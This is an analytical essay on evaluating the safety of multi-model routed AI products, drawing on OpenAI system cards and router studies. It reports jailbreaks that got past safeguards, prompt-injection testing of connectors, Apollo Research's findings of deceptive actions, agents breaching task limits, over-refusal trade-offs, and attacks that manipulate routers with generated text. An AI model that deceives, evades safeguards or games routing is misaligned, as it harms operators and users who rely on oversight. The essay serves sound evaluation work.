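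- Pattern Labs, a security firm, found that it solved 17 of 18 easy hacking challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.
- SecureBio, which works on biological risk, found that the ordinary version refused every prompt in its long and multi-step tests.
- Apollo Research found deceptive actions in 28% of its runs with the helpful-only version, against roughly 4% for the ordinary one.
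- Microsoft's red team ran almost a million hostile conversations and judged the model at least as safe as o3 in most critical areas of harm.
- FAR.AI and Gray Swan attacked the biology safeguards, as did the AI institutes of the US and UK governments, which also tested the model's capabilities.

An assessor can use the argument from the most capable model to apply some of the capability findings to gpt-5-main, but not the findings about deception and refusal. METR also based its conclusions partly on assurances from OpenAI, for example that nothing in the training of gpt-5-thinking encouraged it to hide its reasoning. To extend the conclusions to another member model, an assessor needs the same assurances about that model.

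### Which traffic the safeguards cover

The UK AI Security Institute found several jailbreaks that overcame gpt-5-thinking's refusals without making its answers less capable. OpenAI's monitor flagged the resulting content, except for one jailbreak that got past every layer, which OpenAI was patching when it published the system card. For most of these attacks the monitor was the only layer that worked, so the assessor needs to know which models have a monitor.

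OpenAI states that its two-tier biology protections cover all production traffic of gpt-5-thinking, including the pro setting, and of gpt-5-thinking-mini. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology. For those, a slower reasoning model determines which category of biological threat, if any, the answer falls into and whether the user may see it.

OpenAI reports a recall, the fraction of relevant conversations caught, of 0.960 for the classifier and 0.838 for the reasoning monitor. Multiplying these gives about 80%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of the share of dangerous conversations the whole system catches, because the figures come from different test sets. The classifier was tested on biology conversations in general, and the monitor on hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. Together they might catch much more than 80% of ordinary dangerous requests,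 but less than 80% of requests that disguise their biology.

If both figures had come from the same dangerous conversations, the combined recall would lie between 79.8% and 83.8%, depending on how many of the same ones both tiers missed. The choice of test set therefore matters far more than the multiplication. An assessor should ask for a single recall figure for both tiers together, measured on one set of dangerous conversations. OpenAI was also reusing monitors from an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, and repeated the figures from that product's tests.

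OpenAI doesn't mention gpt-5-main when it describes this monitoring, or when it describes its enforcement, which involves scanning conversations with gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini to find and ban people trying to create a biological threat. There is a reasonable case for this limit, since the safeguards exist because of what gpt-5-thinking might be able to do, and gpt-5-main is probably less capable. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, gpt-5-main scored 25.5% and gpt-5-thinking scored 46.2%. But medical advice is a poor proxy for laboratory skill, and OpenAI's written findings include no biology capability score for gpt-5-main.

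The limit also matters when a conversation passes between models. If gpt-5-main answers the first five messages and gpt-5-thinking the sixth, the scan might cover all six or only the last. Scanning only the last could miss a suspicious pattern across the whole conversation. An assessor would have to ask which messages are scanned, because OpenAI's description leaves this unclear.

### What OpenAI tested in the product itself

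None of OpenAI's published safety results for GPT-5 measures the router's decisions. They omit the share of dangerous requests that went to each model, how often a repeated request took a different route, and the unsafe rate for the mixture of answers that users received. Without the share for each model, nobody outside the company can calculate a blended rate like the one in the worked example.

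OpenAI does report testing the finished product end to end, though, and deserves credit for it. It divided its red teaming into research before deployment, tests of the API's safeguards and tests of the safeguards inside ChatGPT. The programme took more than 5,000 hours and involved over 400 outside testers and experts, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of this effort went into ChatGPT.

The most concrete published result from the product concerns prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Two outside groups spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to services such as email. They reported 47 findings, ten of them notable, and OpenAI changed its safeguards and its handling of connectors before release. Testing a model alone could have missed some of these weaknesses, because part of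 the problem was in the software around it.

A tester who attacks ChatGPT and gets a refusal learns something about the model that answered, but not necessarily about the others. OpenAI did not publish the in-product results by model. If the router sent most of the long, elaborate attacks to gpt-5-thinking, the testers may have spent much of their time on the member model that was hardest to break.

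### Reporting by model or by product

OpenAI has good reasons to report results by model. A result for gpt-5-main stays true when the company retrains the router or changes a usage limit, whereas a result for the product may not. The developer can also see which model to repair. The drop in instruction-following was a problem with gpt-5-main, and a product-wide average would have diluted it. Outsiders can more easily repeat a test on a named model, and assessing the worst-model claim requires results for each model.

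The argument against assessing models one at a time is that nobody uses a model on its own in ChatGPT. A router, a system message and several filters also affect the answer, and faults can arise from how these parts interact. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for documenting AI systems, treats the model card as part of a larger system card or as a separate document linked from it. It names OpenAI's GPT-5 document as an example of a published system card. That document is uneven as a system card, because its account of the biology safeguards covers a system but most of its numbers are for single models.

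Given the choice, an assessor should want results for each model before a product-wide average, because the average can't be broken down by model afterwards. With the per-model results and the share of requests sent to each model, the assessor can estimate the product's average. But that estimate leaves out any other effects of the router or the filters, so it can't replace a test of the product.

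### Later system cards

OpenAI continued to name each model separately in its next releases, first with GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking, and then with the GPT-5.2 models in its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). That card describes the safety measures as largely those of the two earlier cards, so an assessor of GPT-5.2 has to fill in the coverage columns from the older cards and then confirm that each safeguard carried over to the new model with the matching role.

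Each row also needs a date, because results can change between versions of a model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares two versions, gpt-5-aug-15 and gpt-5-oct-3, and the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose from 49% in the first to 52% in the second. The labels don't show which of the product's models was tested, but the August version was presumably the fast model, gpt-5-main, because its accuracy of 0.46 matches that model's launch score and not the 0.55 of gpt-5-thinking.

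#### GPT-5.4 and estimates from real traffic

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) added evidence much closer to ordinary use. Before release, OpenAI took conversations typical of recent GPT-5.2 Thinking traffic, with identifying details removed. It had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final reply to each and used automatic graders to label the replies. From those labels, it estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, leaving about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs.

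This is nearly the number needed for the claim about the average, because these conversations had already reached the previous Thinking model. OpenAI published this estimate only for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If it published one for every member model, along with each model's route share, anyone could calculate a realistic average for the product.

The estimate also leaves out the filters and monitors around the model, so OpenAI expects the true rate of violations in production to be lower. But the estimate can be too low, because traffic changes over time and the test can't fully recreate the conditions of live use. GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote only the last reply in each conversation, so the method can't show how a long conversation would have gone if the new model had written every reply. OpenAI uses the figures mainly to catch large increases in bad behaviour before a release, which seems a reasonable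 use of evidence of this quality.

In the same card, OpenAI replaced its old jailbreak test with a harder one in which the attacker adapts over several turns, so an assessor can't measure progress by comparing the jailbreak scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

#### Capability thresholds apply to single models

A product can contain models on both sides of a threshold, as GPT-5.4 does. OpenAI treats GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in both biology and cybersecurity, but it placed GPT-5.4 mini below High in both. Paying users are switched to mini when they reach a usage limit. OpenAI added the finding about mini in an appendix to the card when mini launched, 12 days after the card first appeared.

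OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.4 mini doesn't reach High in biology because it performs much like GPT-5 on biology tests, and OpenAI now believes GPT-5 never reached High either. It revised its view of GPT-5 because it found the evidence from a randomised trial compelling. In the trial, novices attempted virology tasks in a real laboratory, some with only the internet and others also with AI models from several companies. For the main outcome, 5.2% of those with AI completed the work, against 6.6% of those without.

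The trial is better evidence than any written test, but its result is uncertain. A pooled estimate put the performance of novices with AI at 1.42 times that of novices without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate loss and more than a doubling. GPT-5 was also added only partway through the trial. The trial is unusually useful for assessing routed products because participants could use several models, which brings it closer to testing a combination of models than the single-model evaluations.

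The cybersecurity finding is harder to understand from the published results. OpenAI treats GPT-5.4 Thinking as High because it met the requirements on three benchmarks. The mini version came close on two of them, scoring 81% against 88% on hacking challenges and 83% against 86% on finding and exploiting flaws in web applications. OpenAI published no mini result for the third, which simulates network attacks. That result may well justify the different classification, but an assessor should ask to see it because an earlier mini model beat its larger counterpart on the same test.

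#### GPT-6

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers Astra, OpenAI's most capable widely released model, and has an appendix on two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI ran the main safety evaluations without the surrounding safeguards, to test the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Safety overview* (2026), also focuses on the model itself, and five of its seven main points compare Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

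The jailbreak results for the three models show why each model needs its own row. OpenAI used attacks that other models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. The table gives the percentage of attacks each model resisted.

| Kind of attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
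| Violence, severe | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

If a product moved users from Astra to Luna at a usage limit, the success rate of the high-risk biology attacks would rise from 2.7% to 26.2% before any filter acted. But the models' order varies between rows. For example, Luna resisted more cybersecurity attacks than Sol, and their 95% intervals don't overlap. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

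The capability thresholds again apply to individual models. Astra is at the Critical level for cybersecurity, while OpenAI treats Sol and Luna as High in cybersecurity and biology. It didn't test Luna for Critical capability in biology because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High tests. Here, OpenAI checked how the two models ranked on each test before relying on the argument from a more capable model.

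The safeguards differ because the classifications differ. OpenAI gave Sol and Luna the protections it had designed for the GPT-5.6 versions of those models. Astra has an additional monitor that looks for signs that the model is acting outside the user's instructions. The monitor's coverage depends on the interface as well as the model. It runs in ChatGPT, in the coding product Codex and in the Responses API, one of OpenAI's interfaces for developers. It doesn't run in another developer interface, the Chat Completions API, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through the Responses API, the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation. A coverage table for a current product may therefore need a separate row for each combination of model and interface.

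One of the newer filters monitors the patterns of activity inside a model for signs of a harmful answer. Because those patterns differ between models, OpenAI has to train and tune the filter for each one. When a company adds a fallback model, the assessor should check whether that model has its own version of the filter.

Some of the Astra results do include safeguards. SecureBio tested a protected configuration and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 66.2% and 99%, so the gain in safety came with more unnecessary refusals. Such a test covers the model and its safeguards but not the product's routing, because every request goes to the same model.

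OpenAI came closest to testing a whole product when it tested dots, a set of agents powered by Astra that work continuously on a user's behalf through email, Slack and other services. In one test, OpenAI sent the agents 50,000 simulated emails, including 16,600 attacks, and recorded no successful attack. In another, it gave them a series of related tasks whose limits changed along the way. The share of runs containing a moderate breach of those limits rose from 8.6% with five tasks between the first and the last to 19.7% with ten, an increase that testing single tasks would not have revealed.

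OpenAI also ran GPT-6 Sol inside the dots software for comparison, although the product uses Astra. This changed only the model, and a developer could test each model behind a router in the same way.

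## Testing the models and the router together

The blanks in a coverage table show what still needs testing. Pinned tests can fill in the rows for individual models, but the row for the whole product also depends on the router. An assessor who uses the same prompts in every test can compare the results across rows, because any difference then comes from the product rather than the prompts.

### Predicting the product's unsafe rate

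The procedure has four steps:

1. Send every prompt to every member model in a pinned test, including the fallbacks, and grade the answers. Each model should have the system message, tools and reasoning setting that it has in the product.
2. Send the same prompts to the router and log which model it picks. Repeat this a few times, because the choice may vary, and do it again from an account that has reached its usage limit.
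3. Send the prompts through the product end to end. Use the same graders and policy as before, and record every block, notice and change of model.
4. Use the first two steps to predict the unsafe rate in the third, and compare the prediction with the result.

To make the prediction, the assessor looks up the pinned result of whichever model the router picked for each prompt. Let $r(x_j)$ be the model picked for prompt $x_j$, and $\hat u_i(x_j)$ the fraction of model $i$'s pinned answers to that prompt that were unsafe. For $n$ prompts, the predicted rate is

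$$\hat R_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \hat u_{r(x_j)}(x_j)$$

This lookup works prompt by prompt, so unlike the shortcut based on route shares, it stays accurate when the router sends the hardest prompts to one model. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) considers this kind of lookup sound for single requests, because the request doesn't depend on the router's choice.

Suppose an assessor has 2,000 prompts and a product with two models. The router sends 1,400 prompts to the fast model, which gave unsafe answers to 80 of them in its pinned test. It sends the other 600 to the reasoning model, which gave unsafe answers to four. The predicted rate of unsafe answers is therefore 84 in 2,000, or 4.2%. If the end-to-end test produces only 31, something in the product is probably stopping the rest. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 53, because two independent samples at a rate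 of 4.2% would differ by more than about 25 unsafe answers only one time in 20.

The totals can also match by accident, so the assessor should compare the results for each prompt as well.

| Result | Possible causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer unsafe answers than predicted | A filter blocked some answers, or the product's system message is stricter | Repeat with the filters off |
| More unsafe answers than predicted | A fallback took over, a model is missing from the list, or earlier messages changed the answer | Find out which model wrote each unexpected answer |
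| The right total, but on the wrong prompts | Two errors cancel out, or the answers vary from run to run | Repeat the pinned tests to measure the variation |

A filter can hide a fault in the router, because a blocked answer looks the same to users whichever model wrote it. Testing with the filters off, as OpenAI did in its main evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, exposes the fault. The assessor also needs results with the filters on, because those show what users receive.

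Outsiders without a routing log can still find the lowest and highest unsafe rates that routing alone could produce, by taking the safest and then the least safe pinned result for each prompt. An end-to-end rate clearly outside this range must have another cause, such as a filter. Outsiders can conclude much less from a rate inside the range, because many combinations of routing and filtering could produce it.

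### Conversations that switch models

The prediction is less reliable for conversations, because a different model may have written some of the replies before the last one. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured the effect on ordinary tasks. They had one model write every reply except the last and a second model write the last, then compared the score with that of a conversation the second model wrote alone. They tested every ordered pair of nine models, with 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks.

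On a benchmark where users add instructions in each turn, GPT-5 nano did 13 percentage points better when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did almost 8 points worse when it took over from GPT-5 nano. About a quarter of the model pairs on that benchmark showed an effect at the 95% confidence level, compared with the one in twenty or so expected by chance. Small models often did better after a stronger one, and products usually switch in that order when they reach a usage limit.

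These scores measure the quality of the work, not its safety. An inherited conversation could plausibly affect safety in either direction, since a model might copy an earlier refusal or continue an answer that should have stopped. An assessor can easily adapt the test to measure this by taking conversations that one member model has begun, having a second model write the next reply, and comparing the second model's rate of unsafe replies with its rate when it wrote all the earlier replies itself. Khraishi and colleagues recommend a similar test before any change of fallback, and suggest logging which model wrote each turn. Without that log, an assessor can't tell whether an unsafe answer came from a model's own behaviour or followed a switch.

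*Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (2025) warns of a related risk in a system where several models write parts of the same answer: text from models without safety training could override the guardrails of a model that has them. The paper does not test this.

The right response can also depend on the user's earlier messages. *DailySafe* (2026) changed one earlier user message in each of 60 conversations with images and kept the final request and the assistant's previous replies the same. In one conversation, the user wants to drive into a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance, and the vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high, depending on that message. GPT-6 Sol supported the user's plan in 17% of trials when the earlier message made it risky and in 85% when the message removed the risk. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also changed their decisions. A fallback model that received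 only the final request would lack the fact it needed to decide, so an assessor should check how much of the conversation the product passes on.

Whether long conversations weaken refusals seems to depend on the kind of conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user kept pressing for harmful help. Nearly all responses were safe at the start, but by depth 11 roughly 45% were. In the ordinary and role-playing dialogues of *Persistent Personas?* (2025), by contrast, models refused more unsafe requests as the conversation went on, although in some dialogues they also refused more harmless ones. A single-message test could therefore overestimate safety against persistent attackers and underestimate it with other users.

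The router may also handle long conversations badly. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) surveys routers designed for single requests and finds none that accounts for how a dialogue develops. If a product uses such a router on each new message, the router could send a harmless-looking "now write the second part" to a weaker model than the one that received the original request. The routing log should therefore include whole conversations, not just first messages.

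An assessor can't use pinned tests to predict what happens when an AI agent switches models. Each action changes what the agent sees next, so a different model soon faces a different situation. Gonuguntla measured the effect of switching with two small Qwen models fixing software bugs. She stopped each run partway through, restored the files to their state at that point, and let the other model continue. As a control, she also let the original model continue from the same point, since a model's output can vary even with settings meant to make it repeatable.

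After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the original one in 74% to 77% of runs, against 35% and 6% for the two controls. An evaluator relying on the old logs would have judged 92% to 97% of the later steps against situations that never arose. The models solved at most 3% of the tasks in their original runs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often switching changes the final outcome. It also didn't measure safety, and Bhatti and Vaddina searched for a test of switching during an attack and found none. Until someone publishes such a test, an assessor of a routed agent has to actually run the switches, with a same-model control for each.

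### How many prompts reach each model

A large end-to-end test can still provide little evidence about a model that the router seldom picks. If the router sends 5% of the test prompts to one model, a test with 2,000 prompts will include only about 100 answers from it. Even if none of those answers is unsafe, the model's true unsafe rate could be well above zero.

For a model with unsafe rate $u$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-u)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean result, known as the 95% upper bound:

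$$u_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Test, with no failures | Answers from this model | Upper bound on its unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 end-to-end prompts | about 100 | about 3% |
| 2,000 pinned prompts | 2,000 | about 0.15% |
| 40,000 end-to-end prompts | about 2,000 | about 0.15% |

The pinned test gives a bound 20 times as tight for the same number of prompts. This matters little for the average claim, because a model with a 5% route share and a 3% unsafe rate adds only 0.15 percentage points to the product's rate. But the difference between 3% and 0.15% could decide whether the model is acceptable under the worst-model claim, or as a fallback that might answer everyone during an outage.

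However, the pinned bound is for the whole test set, while the end-to-end bound is for only the prompts that the router sends to this model. If the router sends the model exactly the prompts it handles worst, a rate of 0.15% on the whole set could be 3% on the model's 5% share. The assessor would then have learned nothing extra about the model's actual traffic from the pinned test.

The assessor can use the routing log to solve this problem without generating answers to every prompt. They can run 40,000 prompts through the router alone and keep the 2,000 or so that it assigns to the rare model. Pinning the model and testing it on those prompts bounds its unsafe rate near 0.15% on the requests it would really receive. An assessor who can't use the router separately has to run the full end-to-end test or accept the looser bound.

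All of this assumes the prompts are independent. A hundred rewordings of one request are closer to one test than to a hundred. Bhatti and Vaddina found no successful attacks in 130 runs with each of several defences, which gives an upper bound of 2.8% by a slightly stricter method. But they warn that the runs weren't independent, because they came from only 30 sets of repeats. If the runs carried only as much information as 30 independent ones, the same method would give a bound of almost 12%. Assessors should report how many distinct requests they used as well as the total number of prompts.

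### A router that sent harmful requests to the weaker model

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, carried out the first two steps of the procedure on a small scale. They used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, to test three open-source routers that chose between GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral-7B. They also tried two jailbreaks. GCG uses automated search to find text that makes a model comply, and PAP rewrites the request to be more persuasive.

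Mistral-7B failed on every request, with or without a jailbreak. GPT-4o refused all the plain and GCG requests but failed on 60% of the PAP ones. The routed pair's unsafe rate on plain requests is therefore the share of them that goes to Mistral-7B. The last column below gives this rate, assuming that the published shares hold for plain requests.

| Router | Harmful requests sent to GPT-4o | Predicted unsafe rate |
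|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 4% | 96% |
| BERT classifier | 8% | 92% |
| Language-model classifier | 48% | 52% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |

GPT-4o alone would have had an unsafe rate of zero on these requests. Each of the three routers therefore lost about half or most of that protection, and none did better than choosing a model at random.

The likely reason is that the routers had been trained to predict which model would give the better answer, not which would refuse more reliably. Their training data included about 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. A router learns from these comparisons to estimate the probability that the strong model will win. Kassem and colleagues write the general goal of routing as maximizing $\lambda Q - C$, where $Q$ is answer quality, $C$ is cost and $\lambda$ is the weight on quality, with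 no separate term for harm.

A blunt harmful request is often short and easy to understand, so it doesn't appear to need the expensive model. Voting could make this worse, because a voter who wanted the information may prefer the weak model's answer to the strong model's refusal, which would train the router to send such requests to the weak model.

Other results support the idea that the routers had learned rough associations with topics. They sent nearly all the simplest arithmetic problems to GPT-4o, although a small model could answer them equally well. When the researchers added mathematical or coding keywords to other kinds of request, the routers sent an average of 98% of them to a different model, which suggests that someone could manipulate a router this way.

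The evidence about the training data is less clear. One router sent 48 harmful requests to Mistral-7B, and 45 of them closely resembled training examples. The researchers took this as a sign that the router had learned the behaviour from its data. But they also describe the relevant training data as mostly favouring the strong model, which should have had the opposite effect.

They also tested two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock. One sent 69% of the harmful requests to the larger of two Llama models, and the other sent only 10% to the stronger of two Claude models. The paper reports no failure rates for either pair, and the weaker Claude model may have refused most of the requests, so the second router was not necessarily more dangerous.

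This is early evidence from a small test with old models. The 4% for matrix factorization is two requests out of 50, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 14%. Mistral-7B was also an extreme choice of weak model. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the two main GPT-5 models differed by at most 6.1 percentage points, so the same routing mistake would have done far less damage there. The study still shows why an assessor needs the routing log for harmful prompts in particular, since a router's record on mathematics or writing doesn't show where it will send them.

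### Comparing the router with a single model

An assessor can also use the pinned results to consider whether the product would be safer if it sent every request to one model. The two-model comparison by Bhatti and Vaddina is part of a larger experiment in their October 2026 preprint, *False Floors*.

The researchers' main data came from HELM Safety, a public benchmark with answers from 44 models to 393 harmful requests. Two automated judges had graded the answers, and the researchers counted an answer as harmful if either judge had graded it harmful. Their router used the words of each request to predict each model's risk of giving a harmful answer, then picked the model with the lowest risk.

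The table gives harm rates on categories that the router had not seen in training, beside those of the best single model chosen with hindsight (the hindsight baseline) and from the training data (the training baseline). The gap between the baselines widened as the researchers added more models to choose from:

| Models available | Hindsight baseline | Training baseline | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
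| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

With 44 models, there was always at least one that gave no harmful answers in each part of the test, so no router could have beaten the best model chosen in hindsight. The same router did better on average than the training baseline for every number of models. An evaluator could truthfully report either result.

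#### The price of choosing without hindsight

Bhatti and Vaddina call the difference between the two baselines the selection cost. The selection cost ranged from 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points when they split the requests at random, so that training and test sets contained the same categories. It rose to between 4.5 and 11.3 percentage points when they held whole categories out of training.

Some of this loss comes from luck, because the best of many noisy results usually looks better than it really is. The rest arises because the safest model for one category may not be the safest for another. With two models and a random split, choosing a model from the training data gave the wrong one in about 6% of cases, and each wrong choice lost about 4 percentage points. With held-out categories, the choice was wrong in about 21% of cases, and each wrong choice lost about 20 points.

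#### Where the router gains or loses

A router can differ from a baseline only on the requests it sends to a different model. The study calls the fraction of such requests the deferral rate, $\rho_d$ (this has nothing to do with the deferral rule in a cascade). The edge, $\varepsilon$, is how much less harm the router's choice does than the baseline model on those requests. The router's excess harm is then

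$$\text{harm of router} - \text{harm of baseline} = \rho_d \times (-\varepsilon)$$

For example, the researchers divided the test with all 44 models available into five parts. In three parts, the router picked the training baseline's model for every request. In the other two, it picked another model, whose harm rate was 7.7 points lower, for every request. The average deferral rate was therefore 0.4, and the router reduced harm by $0.4 \times 7.7$, or about 3.1 points. Against the hindsight baseline, the same choices gave the router an edge of −10.2 points.

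An assessor can calculate these quantities from the routing log and the pinned results. The router has little effect when the deferral rate is low, but a high rate with a negative edge means that it is sending requests to worse models.

In this example, the router improved safety without distinguishing between requests, since it used a single model throughout each part of the test. This was typical. The researchers used tuning to set how much weight the router gave to the individual request and to each model's average predicted risk. With held-out categories, tuning nearly always gave the request no weight. With two to five models available, the router sent every request to the training baseline's own model in 82% to 91% of cases.

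The tuning was working correctly, because the request had become a poor guide to whether the answer would be harmful. The predictor ranked a harmful answer above a harmless one about 86% of the time with familiar categories, but only 65% of the time with new ones. Guessing would give 50%. An assessor who sees a good result for a safety router should therefore check how many models it used. If it used only one, the operator could get the same result without a router.

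#### The cost of extra refusals

Choosing a router or baseline only for low harm may favor a model that refuses too much. The safest of the 44 models refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. An operator who replaced a router with this model would reduce harm but turn away more people with legitimate questions. The joint test should therefore include harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and the assessor should report both the unsafe rate and how many of these harmless prompts each model refuses.

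#### How far the results apply

*False Floors* is a preprint that reuses existing benchmarks, and its largest effects come from one of them, HELM. The researchers examined seven safety datasets, and only three passed the statistical test they had set in advance. On one of those three, they had predicted a selection cost of at least 2 percentage points but found about 0.5. Removing HELM's copyright category reduced the difference between random and held-out splits from about 4.1 points to 1.1 for two models.

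The size of the loss also depends on the judge. With 44 models and held-out categories, it was 11.3 points with the two judges combined but only 1.2 with the GPT judge alone. For smaller pools, the loss was larger on held-out categories than on familiar ones with both judges, and that direction is better supported than any particular figure. Most of the routers used fairly simple predictors, and the chat requests were in English and mostly single messages, so a better router in a real product might do more.

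Some studies find gains from routing, as do some tests in the same preprint. When the test categories were familiar, the router beat even the hindsight baseline, by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Bhatti and Vaddina also cite two methods by Lassance and Bock for choosing among classifiers, which beat the best single classifier on 9 and 12 of 15 datasets. *MultiTurnRoute* describes SafeRoute, which sends only difficult inputs to a large safety filter and the rest to a small one, keeping accuracy high with less computation. SafeRoute chooses between filters, not between the models that answer, so its success doesn't show that routing makes answers safer.

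These findings are compatible if routers work well on requests like those in their training data and much less well on new kinds. An operator with stable traffic may gain a good deal from routing, while one worried about new attacks should expect less. An assessor can find out which case applies by splitting the data twice, once at random and once with whole categories held out. Bhatti and Vaddina recommend fixing the baseline before looking at the test results. They also recommend publishing the outcome for each request, so that others can repeat the comparison with a different baseline.

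## Testing whether users can manipulate the router

The tests so far record where a router sends requests when nobody is trying to influence it. Some users will try to influence it, because the choice of model affects what they pay, how good the answer is and sometimes whether they get one. To assess the steering claim, a tester has to measure how often these users can change the route and what they gain by it.

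### Control-plane integrity

Shafran and colleagues use "control plane", a term from computer networking, for the part of a system that decides which models to call. A system has control-plane integrity if the operator's policy on model use still holds when users write requests designed to break it. Their main example is a policy that limits the strong model's share of requests. For a series of $q$ requests, let $\mathbb{I}(i_j)$ be 1 if the router sends request $j$ to the strong model and 0 if it sends it to the weak one. The policy holds if

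$$\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\mathbb{I}(i_j)\le\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an attacker who gets the strong model to answer 3,000 of 10,000 requests has broken the policy, even if all the answers are harmless.

The definition works for any rule that someone can check against a list showing which model answered each request. For example, a safety team could require that at most 1% of questions about biological weapons reach a model without a biology monitor. The operator needs to state its rule in this form before the test, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an attack broke it.

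How well an attack works depends partly on what the attacker knows. An attacker with full knowledge has the router's scoring function and can test wordings on a private copy. Most outsiders would have only a substitute, a different router trained on similar data. They can find wordings that work on the substitute and hope they also work on the real router. Since they don't need to practice on the real router, the operator gets no warning from a run of failed attempts.

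The simplest motive for manipulating the router is to run up the operator's bill. Another is what Shafran and colleagues call arbitrage. For example, an app might charge one cent per request because it expects to send most requests to a cheap model. If the strong model costs five cents per request elsewhere, a user who always reaches it through the app saves four cents each time.

### Results for open-source routers

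Shafran and colleagues tested four open-source routers, including the three that Kassem and colleagues used. The fourth compares each request with similar past requests and picks the model that did better on those. They set every router to send about half of normal requests to the strong model. They then added a short computer-generated text to each request and recorded the upgrade rate, the share of requests bound for the weak model that went to the strong one instead. The test requests were 72 open-ended questions, 100 multiple-choice questions and 100 school mathematics problems.

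When the attacker had full knowledge of the router, the average upgrade rate was 94%, and the strong model received at least 88% of the requests in every test. When the attacker had only a substitute router, the average was 70%. On the multiple-choice questions, the upgrade rate with a substitute ranged from 16% to 82%, depending on which router was the substitute and which was the target.

They also tried random text and four ways of telling the router to treat the request as hard. The table gives averages over the three sets of questions. The downgrade rate is the share of requests that would have gone to the strong model but went to the weak one instead.

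| Router | Tailored text, upgrades | Random text, upgrades | Asking, upgrades | Asking, downgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to past requests | 96% | 68% | 47% | 20% |
| Matrix factorization | 93% | 24% | 0% | 69% |
| BERT classifier | 100% | 38% | 41% | 30% |
| Language-model classifier | 87% | 49% | 17% | 22% |

Asking for the strong model generally worked poorly, and with matrix factorization it backfired. These routers turn the text into a score, so they score a sentence about the request's difficulty like any other text instead of following it as an instruction. By contrast, OpenAI listed the user's stated intent among the inputs to GPT-5's router, so a plain request could change the route by design. Plain requests take almost no effort to test, and a tester should include them even though they failed here.

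Random text moved more than two thirds of the requests bound for the weak model on the similarity router, so a good part of the 96% for tailored text came from the router's general sensitivity to strange input. Any test of a rerouting attack needs a control like this one. Without it, the tester can't tell whether the attack works because of its design or because almost any strange text changes the route, and the operator won't know that ordinary users who paste in garbled text may be changing their routes by accident.

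The added text did little damage to the answers. On the open-ended questions, average scores on a ten-point scale changed by at most 0.1. On the mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67% because the strong model was much better at them. These scores are higher than the strong model's own 57%, so the sampled problems may have been easier than usual. The models sometimes wrote that part of the request was garbled, but answered it anyway.

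### Results for commercial routers

In late 2024, Shafran and colleagues tested three commercial services with the 72 open-ended questions. They knew nothing about how these services' routers worked and reused the texts made for the open-source ones.

The upgrade rate alone doesn't show how much traffic moved, because it ignores how many requests were going to the strong model anyway. If $s$ is the strong model's original share, $U$ the upgrade rate and $D$ the downgrade rate, the share changes by

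$$\Delta s = (1-s)\,U - s\,D$$

| Service | Strong model's share before | Upgrade rate | Downgrade rate | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | 79% to 91% | 0% | about +44 points |
| NotDiamond | 82% | 15% to 21% | 1% to 3% | about +2 points |
| OpenRouter | 4% | 100% for some texts, 0% for others | 0% | +96 points or none |

On NotDiamond, the downgrades cancelled about half of the upgrades. Only 13 of the 72 questions went to the weak model before the attack, so an upgrade rate of 19% amounts to two or three questions. On Unify, the attack multiplied the cost of the whole set by about 1.7.

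Nine of the 40 texts made OpenRouter send every question to GPT-4o and raised the total cost from \$0.03 to \$0.25, while the other 31 had no effect. The average success rate of 22.5% therefore doesn't describe any single text. An attacker would keep a text that works, so a report should give the best result as well as the average.

The services have probably changed since then, so the percentages aren't a sound basis for judging them today. But the experiment showed that an outsider could change routes in working commercial products without seeing their internals.

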